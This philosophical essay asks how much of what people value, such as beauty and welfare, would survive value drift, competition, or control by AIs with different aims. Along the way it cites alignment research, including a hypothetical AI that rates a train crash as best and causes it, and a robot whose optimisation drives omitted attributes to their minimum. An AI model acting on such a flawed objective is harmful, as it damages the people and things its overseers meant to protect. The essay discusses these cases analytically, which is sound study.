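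Suppose the thrifty builders of the year 3000 don't know whether a hillside is rock or clay, and think each equally likely. Deep foundations cost 4 and work on both. Shallow foundations cost 1 on rock, but on clay they fail and the total bill is 11. Without a survey, shallow foundations would cost 6 on average, so the builders dig deep and pay 4. With a survey, they would dig deep only on clay, and pay 2.5 on average. The survey is therefore worth 1.5 to them. Knowing which ancient sea left the clay is worth nothing to them if it doesn't affect where or how they build. Bostrom notes that in such models generally, information that will never affect your decisions has zero value, assuming you don't value knowledge for its own sake.

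Forethought illustrates the resulting shortfall with two book owners. Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob finds it useful to be well read. Alice will end up with far more books, including many she never opens. (If what you value is reading and not owning, of course, you may prefer Bob's library.)

The useful part of knowledge might still be large, because nobody can tell in advance what will be useful. The mathematician G. H. Hardy took pride in doing work of no practical use, but his subject, number theory, is now used to protect bank transfers. Practical people who have noticed such cases will pay for some research that looks useless, in case it proves useful. But they will pay for less of it as fewer useful discoveries remain. A civilization that already had every technology it could use would have no practical reason to find out how the dinosaurs lived.

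An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and Bostrom points out that it might prefer to do without if knowledge takes up time or storage. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Competition is fairly likely to ensure that useful truths about the world are recorded somewhere, but it gives much less assurance that there will be people who understand the world.

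### Beauty that nobody ordered

Much of the beauty that people now enjoy arose without anyone aiming at it. Nobody made the mountains, and flowers are colorful because color attracts insects. The world was full of beauty before there were any people, so the coincidence argument can't show that beauty is unlikely without people who aim at it.

Preserving natural beauty requires leaving it alone, and descendants who are indifferent to it may have no reason to do that. Bostrom argues that an agent with advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, so agents with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire more of both. A mountain range contains a great deal of matter, so descendants who don't dislike mountains might still take one apart if they had a better use for the stone.

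The question is more open for things that people build. The Salginatobel Bridge in Switzerland won its design competition largely because it was cheap, and engineers now travel to see it. Its builders saved money with a thin concrete arch, which is beautiful over a gorge, but builders trying to save money also put up gray sheds. There seems to be no general rule, which suggests that a world of thrifty builders would contain some lovely structures and many ugly ones.

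Display is a more hopeful case, because it can reward beauty fairly directly. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit peacock can bear, which is why it impresses peahens. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers whether art, music and play might survive for the same reason, as hard-to-fake signals of hidden qualities. If so, descendants who wanted only to impress each other might still fill the world with beautiful things.

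Bostrom is skeptical that beings who aim only to show their worth would still produce beauty. Many displays in nature are connected with sexual selection, and technologically advanced beings may not reproduce sexually. They may also have easier ways to prove their worth. A bank would already rather see your accounts than your watch, and if an auditor could inspect minds directly, no one would need poetry as evidence of wit. Many extravagant displays also have little beauty, and Bostrom asks whether future signals would resemble the nightingale's song or a toad's croak. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, for example, chiefs competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of wealth.

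He acknowledges that these are reasons for doubt, not a prediction. The point about auditing seems the strongest, because it applies even if courtship survives. A display lasts only while it is the best way to convince somebody, but a person who loves the song for itself has a reason to keep it even after a better way appears. Beauty is therefore more likely to survive competition if some taste for it survives too.

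### Minds that fare well

Beings that can fare well or badly generally prefer to fare well and will act on that preference, so ordinary self-interest tends to produce at least some welfare. Beauty lacks this advantage, because a valley has no interest in being beautiful.

Forethought thinks self-interest wouldn't lead people far enough toward realizing the object. Self-interested people have no reason to create additional happy lives that don't benefit them, and they might well create miserable lives that do, such as digital servants. The best experiences might also be possible only for very different minds, in which case nobody could have them without becoming someone else.

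Competition could make matters worse by changing what kinds of minds there are. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* imagines a time when people can upload their minds, that is, run them on computers. To compete, uploads begin to buy mental abilities instead of maintaining their own. They rent arithmetic from a specialist and leave their decisions to a certified executive module that makes better ones. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and lose ground to those who don't. Eventually there might be a rich and extremely complex society with nobody in it whose welfare matters, which Bostrom describes as, in a sense, uninhabited.

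This outcome requires that abilities work best when separated. But perhaps the arithmetic, language and executive modules have to fit together so closely that the most efficient package is roughly a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it.

In his other scenario the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humor, love, games and dancing helped our ancestors to reproduce, or came along with things that did, but they may bring no advantage in the future. Poverty would make this more likely, and uploads could become poor quickly because they can copy themselves. If their population doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, then after a year there would be 4,096 times as many of them sharing twice the output, and their average income would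 be 1/2,048 of what it was.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways beings with richer lives could be outcompeted. They could lose their resources and die out, or they could survive as a shrinking share of a growing population. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants welfare to exist and doesn't mind what else exists. If happy people fall from the whole economy to a hundredth of it while the economy grows a thousandfold, they have ten times the resources they started with. But Bostrom doubts that they could hold off their competitors forever.

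Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) is more optimistic. It compares two civilizations that start to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible, and their expansion produces much less welfare, or even misery. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they too can expand at close to the maximum speed. If the two split the universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

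Shulman's argument concerns people who aim at happiness, so it gives no support to the hope that welfare will appear as a by-product. It does suggest that competition need not eliminate the aim. But the Eudaimonians have to make sure that their colonists still care about happiness when the time comes to settle down, whereas the Locusts only need successors that keep spreading. If such checks reduced the ratio of Eudaimonians to Locusts by 1% per generation, it would halve about every 70 generations. That calculation assumes compound growth, but colonists who can't travel faster than light can't keep doubling their territory at a fixed rate. Checking would be a greater disadvantage in a crowded economy than on an empty frontier.

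Hanson suggested to Grace that customer demand would lead makers to build conscious AIs. If customers care whether AIs are conscious, they will want ones that at least seem to be, and the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious may be to make it conscious. He guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for an assistant, chauffeur or cook that had experiences. Grace thought people might prefer one that didn't, and she wasn't sure that conscious joy was a cheap module that anyone could add.

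The proposal also depends on customers who care, so it is another case in which someone who cares about the object pays others to realize it. If the customers' descendants stop caring, the premium disappears. Customers would also be paying for workers who seem content, because such workers are pleasant to have around, but many unhappy waiters have learned to seem content. Hanson himself observed that people already suppress their feelings at work because their colleagues prefer it.

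Heylighen's account of where values come from suggests a different source of experience. He argues that living things have to keep repairing and feeding themselves, and that natural selection has given them internal signals of what is likely to help or harm them. An animal can spit out a bitter berry without first being poisoned. He thinks that feeling requires this kind of bodily vulnerability, and that language models lack it because they produce outputs for others and have no drive to maintain themselves. If he is right, descendants who had to fend for themselves would be more likely to have welfare than descendants built as tools. But their welfare might be bad, because signals like bitterness work by being unpleasant, and selection doesn't favor pleasure over pain when pain works as well.

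### Barnett and Greenblatt on welfare from other minds

Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt have argued over whether AIs that didn't share human preferences would create as much welfare as humans would. They took the standpoint of a total utilitarian, who ranks futures by the total amount of welfare in them. On this view, welfare counts whether or not those who create it share the utilitarian's values, so the dispute is a test of how much of a valued object can arise as a by-product of other aims.

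Barnett saw no clear reason to expect less welfare from such AIs. He expected AIs trained largely on human writing, with many human concepts, rather than machines that turn the universe into paperclips. He thought the AIs' preferences would differ from ours somewhat as an employee's differ from an employer's.

His first premise was that these AIs would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple creature that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably arisen more than once. An AI with an odd goal could also enjoy achieving it, just as people enjoy getting a luxury watch, though wanting one is hardly nobler than wanting a paperclip. Another participant replied that pleasure and pain may solve a problem that animals have and AIs don't. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain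 at the same time, whereas the usual training methods adjust an AI from outside. He put the chance that something like this was right at about 20%, but said he had made the number up.

Barnett's next premise was that humans don't aim at total welfare either. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people bring conscious creatures into existence mainly for food. Many people would also rather leave wild habitats alone than fill them with happy beings. So AIs might be as utilitarian as we are, or more so.

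Greenblatt answered that selfishness and thoughtlessness would probably affect both sides and so cancel out. The important group was the minority who reflect and want to do good on a large scale. He thought that nearly all future welfare would come from people trying to create it, and very little from economic activity with other purposes. This minority might not need much wealth, because if most people compete for status by buying land on Earth or the best-looking stars, those who want vast amounts of computation to run happy minds could buy it cheaply.

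A small model shows what each of them requires. Suppose a share s of resources goes to creating welfare on purpose. A unit of resources yields 1 unit of welfare when nobody aims at welfare and d times as much when somebody does, so total welfare per unit of resources is sd + (1 − s). The numbers below are invented.

| Share used to create welfare on purpose | Total if aiming doubles the yield | Total if aiming multiplies it by 1,000 |
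|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.001 | about 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | about 101 |

If aiming at welfare only doubles the amount produced, it hardly matters who is in charge. If it multiplies the amount by 1,000, a civilization that devotes a tenth of its resources to welfare produces about a hundred times as much as one that devotes nothing. Greenblatt's argument therefore requires both that this multiplier, d, is large and that humans would devote a larger share of resources, s, to welfare than AIs would, and Barnett can dispute either claim.

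On d, Barnett replied that an AI which makes itself extremely happy for selfish reasons adds as much welfare as one that does the same for somebody else. Greenblatt thought there would be too few selfish beings, since about ten billion humans, however blissful, would use the universe's resources very inefficiently. That is a good answer if selfish beings want only a limited amount for themselves. But Forethought points out that somebody could value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Such a person would fill galaxies with happiness for purely selfish reasons.

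The human record on s is mixed. Greenblatt believed that the richest people devote large fractions of their wealth to what they at least call altruism, and expected this to increase. But by Forethought's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away only about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that income. Very little of that money goes to creating happy beings.

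The participant who had questioned AI consciousness argued that we should expect even less from AIs. Suppose there are a million possible value systems, and humans and AIs each hold a thousand of them in equal strength. A value that we know some humans hold then has a thousandth of the weight among humans, but on average only a millionth among AIs if their values are a random draw. Barnett answered that the values of AIs trained on human writing would not be a random draw, and that wanting to create good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of mind might arrive at. He also asked why the argument didn't apply to the next generation of humans, since utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago. The reply was that future humans will share more of our background than AIs will. This is plausible for the next few generations, but less so for people in the year 3000.

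Much of their remaining disagreement was about reflection. Greenblatt expected thoughtful humans who reflected to converge, to a considerable extent, on views like those he would reach himself, and expected AIs to do so less. Even two groups who both wanted good experiences might disagree about which experiences were best, and by his standards the other group's choice could easily be a hundred times less valuable for the same amount of computation. Barnett, who is not a moral realist, doubted that reflection would make anyone's views converge, and asked what was so special about the human species.

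Greenblatt said that his considerations made no clear and strong case against such AIs. He guessed that leaving the future to other humans might divide its value, as he saw it, by 5 to 20, and that leaving it to AIs with other preferences might divide it by 20 to 100. On those figures, humans would deliver 5% to 20% of what he wanted and AIs 1% to 5%, so most of the loss would come from handing the future to anyone else at all.

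## How much is lost when descendants' aims are close but different

Greenblatt expected to lose at least four fifths of what he wanted by leaving the future to other humans, although they share many of his concerns. Even if descendants care about welfare and beauty as you do, and only weigh them a little differently, your loss may not be small. It depends on how your values combine the things you care about, and on how hard your descendants pursue their own aims.

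### Dividing a hundred units

Suppose descendants have 100 units of resources to divide between welfare, w, and beauty, b. You care equally about both, and the first lovely valley means more to you than the hundredth. Two formulas fit this description:

- V = √w + √b, in which the goods add up,
- V = √(w × b), in which they multiply.

Both rank an even split highest, but they disagree about uneven ones.

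| Units for welfare and beauty | Score if goods add | Share of the best | Score if goods multiply | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| 80 and 20 | 13.4 | 95% | 40 | 80% |
| 99 and 1 | 10.9 | 77% | 9.9 | 20% |
| 100 and 0 | 10 | 71% | 0 | 0% |

Descendants who care m times as much about welfare as about beauty might maximize m√w + √b, where w and b are the resources they spend on each. The total is highest when one more unit would add the same amount in either place, which happens when m/√w = 1/√b, so they spend m² times as much on welfare as on beauty. They choose the 80/20 split if they care twice as much about welfare, and 99/1 if they care roughly ten times as much.

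The form of V therefore matters as much as the size of the drift. A person whose V adds goods together loses 29% when descendants don't care about beauty at all, while a person whose V multiplies them loses 80% even when descendants give beauty a tenth of the weight they give welfare.

You can find out which formula is closer to your own values by comparing a future full of happy people but without beauty to a future that contains nothing at all. If your goods multiply, both are worthless. Few people would say this about beauty, but many more would say it about consciousness, because they see no point in a galaxy of libraries and concert halls if nobody in it ever experiences anything.

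How different the descendants' world looks is a poor guide to how much value is lost. Suppose you value each unit of welfare at 51 points and each unit of beauty at 49, without diminishing returns, and your descendants value them the other way around. If there are resources for 100 units in total, you would produce only welfare, while they would produce only beauty. Their world would score 4,900 points by your values, about 96% of the 5,100 yours would have scored.

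### When one part goes missing

In *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that a future which doesn't inherit human values in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. He would welcome a galactic civilization of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose life stories he couldn't follow, but he thought that even this would depend on values that most possible minds lack.

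Each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves out one part of human value. A mind with nearly all our values, but not our dislike of repetition, might find the best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy most but not care whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them, though Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether such a mind was possible. He thought that more than one of these omissions would ruin the future by itself, but he didn't think that every one would. In terms of the formulas, he thought that several parts of human value multiply.

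Yudkowsky argues that a capable mind need not get bored as people do, even though boredom is useful. He draws on the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting known ones. Someone who will eat out a thousand times in a new city should try many restaurants at first, because they can return to a good one for years. Eventually, further search is unlikely to improve on the favorite by enough to matter. An agent that wanted only good dinners would then order the same dish every night. People tire of it because they also want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a peculiarity of how we evolved.

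This is a good reason not to count on boredom in every possible mind, but a weaker reason to think that a future without boredom would be worthless. At least one of his readers didn't find the repeated experience so terrible. Another compared values to the beams holding up a tower, where losing one of four large beams is worse than losing one of twenty-five small ones. If your values were a sum of twenty-five equal parts, losing one would remove 4% of the total.

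A third reader denied that the parts matter in themselves. The chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions with a function of 8,000 parts, but its programmers could have discarded these and worked out new ones from the aim of winning at chess. Perhaps our values are likewise details that serve some simpler aim. Someone replied that if Deep Blue had enjoyed acting on the 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, even if it kept winning. The reply is right about anything we value as an end, but it doesn't settle how many of the parts we value that way.

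### Why close aims separate at the extremes

In Yudkowsky's examples, a value is missing entirely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *An even deeper atheism* that people conclude more broadly from such cases that pursuing slightly wrong values with extreme thoroughness tends to produce something worthless or horrible.

The usual explanation starts from the fact that two sets of values can agree about ordinary options without agreeing about all options. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares this to train lines in the San Francisco area. Any of the lines will take you from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that one goes on to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious people agree that we should give to charity and not rob the poor. But Alexander suggests that, taken to the limit, utilitarianism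 would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious view would have us singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

Forethought gives an example of how similar aims could diverge. People who think welfare is pleasure and people who think it is getting what you want both favor good health, which helps with either. Once everyone is healthy and technology can shape lives more precisely, the first group may want a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have few desires left to satisfy.

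Suppose descendants act on a function W, which equals V, the function that represents your values, plus an error. If V and the error are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, options with a W-score of 6 have an average V-score of 3, and options with a W-score of 10 have an average V-score of 5. On average, V rises by half as much as W, so you still benefit when descendants pursue W harder.

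The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if V has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, and the two are independent, then the average V of options above a given W-score falls back to the average of all options as that score rises. This happens because the options with the highest W-scores got them through huge errors, which are no evidence of high V. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that with some heavy-tailed errors, further pursuit of W can even lower V.

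Descendants inherit much of what they value from us, so their "errors" are unlikely to be independent of our values. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyzed optimization without assuming independence. They found that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect optimization has when both the values and the errors have light tails, but they also constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error in which too much optimization does harm. Nobody has measured how heavy the tail of the error is between one generation's values and another's, so we know from these theorems what kind of loss to worry about, but not how much to worry.

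Falling back to the average is also worse for some people than for others. As Carlsmith notes, the argument ends in disappointment for someone who finds a random arrangement of matter and energy boring. But someone who wanted only that nobody suffer might be content with such an arrangement, because it would almost certainly contain no one who could suffer.

There is a limit to how badly two functions can part ways. Suppose V and W never differ by more than ε on any future. Let v be the future that is best by V and u the one that is best by W. Then

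V(u) ≥ W(u) − ε ≥ W(v) − ε ≥ V(v) − 2ε.

If descendants' values, W, score every achievable future within ε of the score your values give it, then the future that is best by W is at most 2ε worse by your values than the best achievable one. The loss can be disastrous only if the two sets of values disagree greatly about some future the descendants can bring about. "Slightly different values" can mean values with similar descriptions or values that score all achievable futures similarly, and the 2ε limit covers only the second kind. Leaving out boredom, for example, is a small change to a description of human values, but it greatly changes how one ranks a universe that repeats a single experience forever.

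### What happens to things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about incomplete objectives. A human cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The human's utility rises with every attribute, and the robot's objective rises with every attribute it includes. Increasing any attribute uses up resources that all of them share, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its objective until no further increase is possible or the objective grows without limit.

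If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources for something its objective includes, so the state would not be final.

Omitting something of value need not be disastrous. In the example with welfare and beauty, descendants who care only about welfare reduce beauty to zero, but someone for whom the two goods add up still keeps 71%. The main theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is worse. It assumes that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact.) Then, for any utility level, however low, complete optimization of the robot's objective will leave the human at or below that level if an omitted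 attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind described.

To see why the lowest level matters, suppose beauty can fall below zero, as when a quarry scars a plain hillside. Each unit of ugliness frees one more unit for welfare but lowers your score by a tenth of a point. With 100 units of ugliness, your score is √200 − 10, or about 4.1. With 300, it is √400 − 30, or −10. Descendants who care only about welfare will create as much ugliness as they can, because each unit increases welfare.

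Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an example in which the loss comes late. A website ranks content by advertising revenue and engagement quality, leaving out diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first because the early trade-offs are worth making, then levels off and falls. People who judged such a ranking by its early results would approve of it.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful for descendants. The robot gives omitted attributes no weight, while descendants may care about beauty a little. Even a tenth of the weight raises the multiplying score from zero to 20%. The assumption that every improvement uses resources also excludes the thrifty builders, whose valleys are lovely without using any extra. And the robot never stops seeking more resources. Descendants who wanted comfortable lives and then lost interest in further resources would leave many mountains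 standing.

The paper considers two remedies. One is to require the robot to leave unchanged the attributes its objective omits, so that any gain by that objective is also a gain for the human. The other is for the human to revise the objective whenever it starts to favor the wrong things. People who die long before the year 3000 can't make such revisions, though each generation can argue with the next while both are alive.

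Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth (2026) found the theorem insightful but objected that it considers too few kinds of imperfect objective. An objective could depend on every attribute and still be simpler than human values. This describes most heirs better, since they tend to have a cruder version of what their grandparents cared about rather than the same list with one item missing. However, Cross and colleagues find conditions under which an objective that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic.

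### Possible ruin and likely ruin

In another of their models, a human and an AI each rate every possible state of the world from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Training limits the fraction of states they disagree about. If the human rates no state as perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough to allow a catastrophe.

One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. A human assigns a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two outcomes in which only one train turns, and 0 to the outcome in which both turn and crash. An AI could agree on the first three values but assign 1 to the crash, in which case it would crash the trains.

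The human can tolerate more disagreement if more states are perfect. Suppose 30 of 100 states are perfect and the human assigns at least three different values across the 100 states. A catastrophe then requires the AI to disagree with the human about at least 31 states, because it has to rate all 30 perfect states lower than the human does and one of the worst states higher.

These results concern whether a ruinous set of values *exists* within a given distance of ours, not whether descendants are likely to have it. If you picked one of the four railway outcomes at random and gave it a random new value between 0 and 1, the crash would rank highest only one time in forty.

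But the odds get worse as the number of options grows. Imagine a million possible futures, of which 10,000 are good and the rest nearly worthless. You rate each good one 0.9. Your descendants agree with you about all but 20 futures, chosen at random, to which they give random values between 0 and 1. There is an 88% chance that they rate at least one of the 20 above 0.9. If they always take the top-ranked future, they will then take one of these, and it will almost certainly be worthless. If they instead chose at random among all the futures they rated 0.9 or higher, they would pick a misjudged one only about twice in ten thousand times. Cross and colleagues recommend AI designs that work roughly this way, choosing at random from the best fraction of their options.

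Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's cases are very particular kinds of small difference. She points out that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But computers trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. So the important question is which differences actually arise.

For human descendants over the next few centuries, the record supports Grace's view. Most of Hopster's examples are changes in how much a value matters or what it covers, such as privacy coming to cover information, and none resembles the loss of boredom or consciousness. Biology also protects some values more than others. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave an evolved alien species a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of humanlike boredom, and a low chance of a sense of humor. Descendants who redesigned their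 own minds would lack this biological protection.

The comparison with faces has another weakness. A face generator reliably draws noses because training compares its output with real faces and corrects it. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky argues that experience corrects false beliefs in a similar way, but not wrong ultimate aims, and an anti-realist should agree. Small changes in values can therefore accumulate uncorrected.

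Whether small changes in values add up to a large loss depends on their direction. Suppose people now care equally about welfare and beauty, and each of the 39 generations before the year 3000 gives beauty 5% less weight than the last. Beauty then ends up with about 14% of the weight of welfare, and the resulting split keeps 80% of the value by present standards if the goods add and 27% if they multiply. If each generation instead moves the weight 5% up or down at random, a typical result keeps about 99% if the goods add and 95% if they multiply. Values that change at random may thus stay close to ours for a long time, but steady pressure in one direction, such as the competition that Bostrom feared, can cause great losses through small changes.

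### Fussy and easygoing values

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines how close a decent future would come to the best we could achieve. It calls values easygoing if they rate a wide range of futures as close to the best, and fussy if they rate only a narrow range that highly.

The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, which is one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile. Scores in between are defined by gambles. For example, a future scores 0.3 if you are indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future that scores above 0.5 is "mostly great."

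Forethought tests values against a future it calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives on Earth or beyond. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. By some people's values, this future might still have a large flaw that its inhabitants never notice, though many people would happily settle for it. It might be far too small, mistreat digital minds, or be devoted to the wrong kind of happiness.

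A single flaw could matter this much if the value of the future is a product of several factors. Forethought imagines five, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, and one better than 75% of the others scores 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which stands in for the best feasible one, scores about 0.48. So the future at the 75th percentile achieves only 7% of what was feasible. If you averaged the factors instead of multiplying them, that future would achieve about two thirds.

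This is the difference between the two columns of the welfare and beauty table, extended to more goods. The model explains how values *could* be fussy, and Forethought supports it with cases such as a life that goes well in every respect except for severe chronic pain. But someone who would much prefer an ugly, happy world to an empty one values at least two goods, welfare and beauty, that don't multiply in this way.

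On some views, a future can also lose most of its possible value by being too small. On a *linear* view, twice the resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much. Forethought estimates that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even filling every galaxy would not be enough, because the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all others. In one survey that Forethought cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

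Few people think value increases linearly without limit. Anyone who did would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. A more natural view is that value has an upper bound, so that after enough flourishing, more adds little. Forethought argues that most bounded views are also fussy. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilizations, then humanity can change the total only slightly, and for such small changes the view is nearly linear in practice.

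If the bound applies only to the difference humanity makes, it matters how the view combines good things and bad things. If we measure both in star systems, and one star system of flourishing takes us halfway to the upper bound, then one possible formula for the value of g star systems of good is 1 − 2^(−g). A civilization could fill all 10²² stars we could reach, with flourishing at every star but one and misery at the remaining one.

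- If you value the goods and the bads separately and then subtract, you get about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is not mostly great.
- If you subtract the bads from the goods first and then apply the formula, you get almost exactly 1.

On the first method, one part in 10²² of bad things is enough to keep a future from being mostly great. The second method is easygoing, but Forethought thinks it has strange results. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel some larger number of galaxies of happiness. By the formula above, adding two happy star systems would then raise the future's value from 0, the same as extinction, to 0.75, which counts as mostly great.

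Forethought concludes that easygoing views are unlikely to be correct. An anti-realist can give this conclusion less weight than a realist can, because they are asking which view describes what they care about. Odd implications are a reason to reconsider a view, but if an anti-realist does so and is still satisfied with a few thousand lovely valleys and a hundred billion happy people, no further fact makes their view fussy. Many people may have no settled view about 10²² stars.

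A future can score low and still be good, because Forethought scores futures by how close they come to the best feasible one. It describes some futures that might score low as truly wonderful in absolute terms. Its illustrative scores for common-sense utopia are 0.8 on a bounded view of value and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, though the people in it are equally happy in both cases.

Drift causes only part of the shortfall from the best outcome, because descendants who shared your values would fall short of it too. If they would achieve 0.0003 by your linear values, and descendants with different aims would achieve 0.0001, drift removes two thirds of the value you would otherwise have had but accounts for only 0.0002 of the shortfall.

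### The same test for people alive now

These arguments apply to any two people whose values differ, even if they live at the same time. Carlsmith asks what the arguments imply about people alive today.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a universe that repeats the best experience over and over, or a life of perfect experiences inside a machine. If Yudkowsky is right that such futures are nearly worthless, then by his standards these friends are not much better than an AI that wants only paperclips. People who are alike in most ways can also have values that lead to opposite futures. Carlsmith mentions classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They may read the same blogs and give to the same charities, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe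 with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would be content to leave it empty.

Carlsmith describes the claim that reflection would bring everyone together as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and Forethought argues that anti-realists in particular have little reason to believe it. If there were a single correct way to reflect, people who followed it might converge, but an anti-realist who preferred a different way would have no reason to follow it. People therefore have to decide for themselves how to resolve conflicts among their values, how much to trust intuition over simplicity, and how far from their starting point they are willing to go.

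Two classical utilitarians can still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People with other moral views can also disagree about what matters besides welfare, how to trade one good against another, and how quickly returns diminish. If two people had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, they would agree on all ten only about 35% of the time. Whether a disagreement would mean losing much of what either person values depends on the form of their values, and the same is true of disagreements between us and our descendants.

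Carlsmith extends the argument to a conclusion he doesn't believe, that the only safe ruler of the universe is you at this moment. Your values may shift slightly when you read a book or fall in love, so if slight differences are ruinous, you can't trust yourself next year either. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he thinks that avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting some part of the argument or adding a further claim, for example that human reflection converges after all.

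Someone who thinks that even small differences in aims would lose most of what they value should conclude that the people around them would already lose most of it, so later drift would have less effect. Someone who finds this absurd should explain what makes their neighbors safe, and then check whether it is also true of descendants. If neighbors are safe because they share a similar body and upbringing, biological descendants may be safe for a while, but others may not be. If neighbors are safe because they want limited things, any descendants who want limited things would be safe too.

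Another possibility is that neighbors are safe because none of them is in charge. Carlsmith suspects that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining anyone with complete power over the future. Suppose you want an even split between welfare and beauty, while one neighbor cares only about welfare and another only about beauty. When either neighbor controls all 100 units, you keep 71% of your value if the values of the two goods add, and none if they multiply. When each controls 50, you get the even split you wanted, though neither shares your values.

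Dividing the world between descendants with different aims works only if every good has someone who cares about it, and if the goods are still worth having separately. If you want happy people living among beautiful things, you will not be satisfied with happy people in ugly surroundings in one half of the world and beautiful, empty valleys in the other. The two groups would have to cooperate to produce what you want.

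## Bargains, law and regard for predecessors' wishes

An atheist mason may repair a cathedral because a law protects it, the parish pays him, or his late grandmother loved it. He doesn't share the faith it serves, but he deliberately repairs it for people who do or did. If people in the year 3000 don't care about beauty, they could still produce it for any of the same reasons.

### What law protects

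Robin Hanson thinks we should worry more about law than about values. If you had to move to another country, he argues, you wouldn't choose it by how its inhabitants answer surveys about values. You would want a place where you could earn a living, buy things you like cheaply, and not worry about thieves. If you were retired, you wouldn't even need its people to want your skills. Hanson thinks the same holds for a future in which robots are vastly more capable than humans. As long as they respected our property, we could live comfortably among them on our savings, however strange their interests were.

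In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that if a powerful AI were neutral about some of our values, we couldn't expect the world to conform to those values in the long run. Hanson sees no reasons to fear such beings beyond those people have for fearing foreigners. Our ancestors feared strangers because they could keep the peace only with people they knew, but trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people with little in common. Richer neighbors may outbid us for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, but this is worse when they share our tastes, since people who prefer mountains leave the coast to us. Others may also attack or rob us, and to prevent this Hanson proposes better ways to make commitments and monitor one another. He later added that he wasn't saying values make no difference, only that dwelling on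 them distracts people from worrying effectively.

Chalmers, however, was asking what the world would contain, while Hanson explains how a person could live safely in it. Law serves you well if you want to live in peace and keep your house, but if you want lovely valleys to exist in the year 3000, property law mainly protects the valleys whose owners love them.

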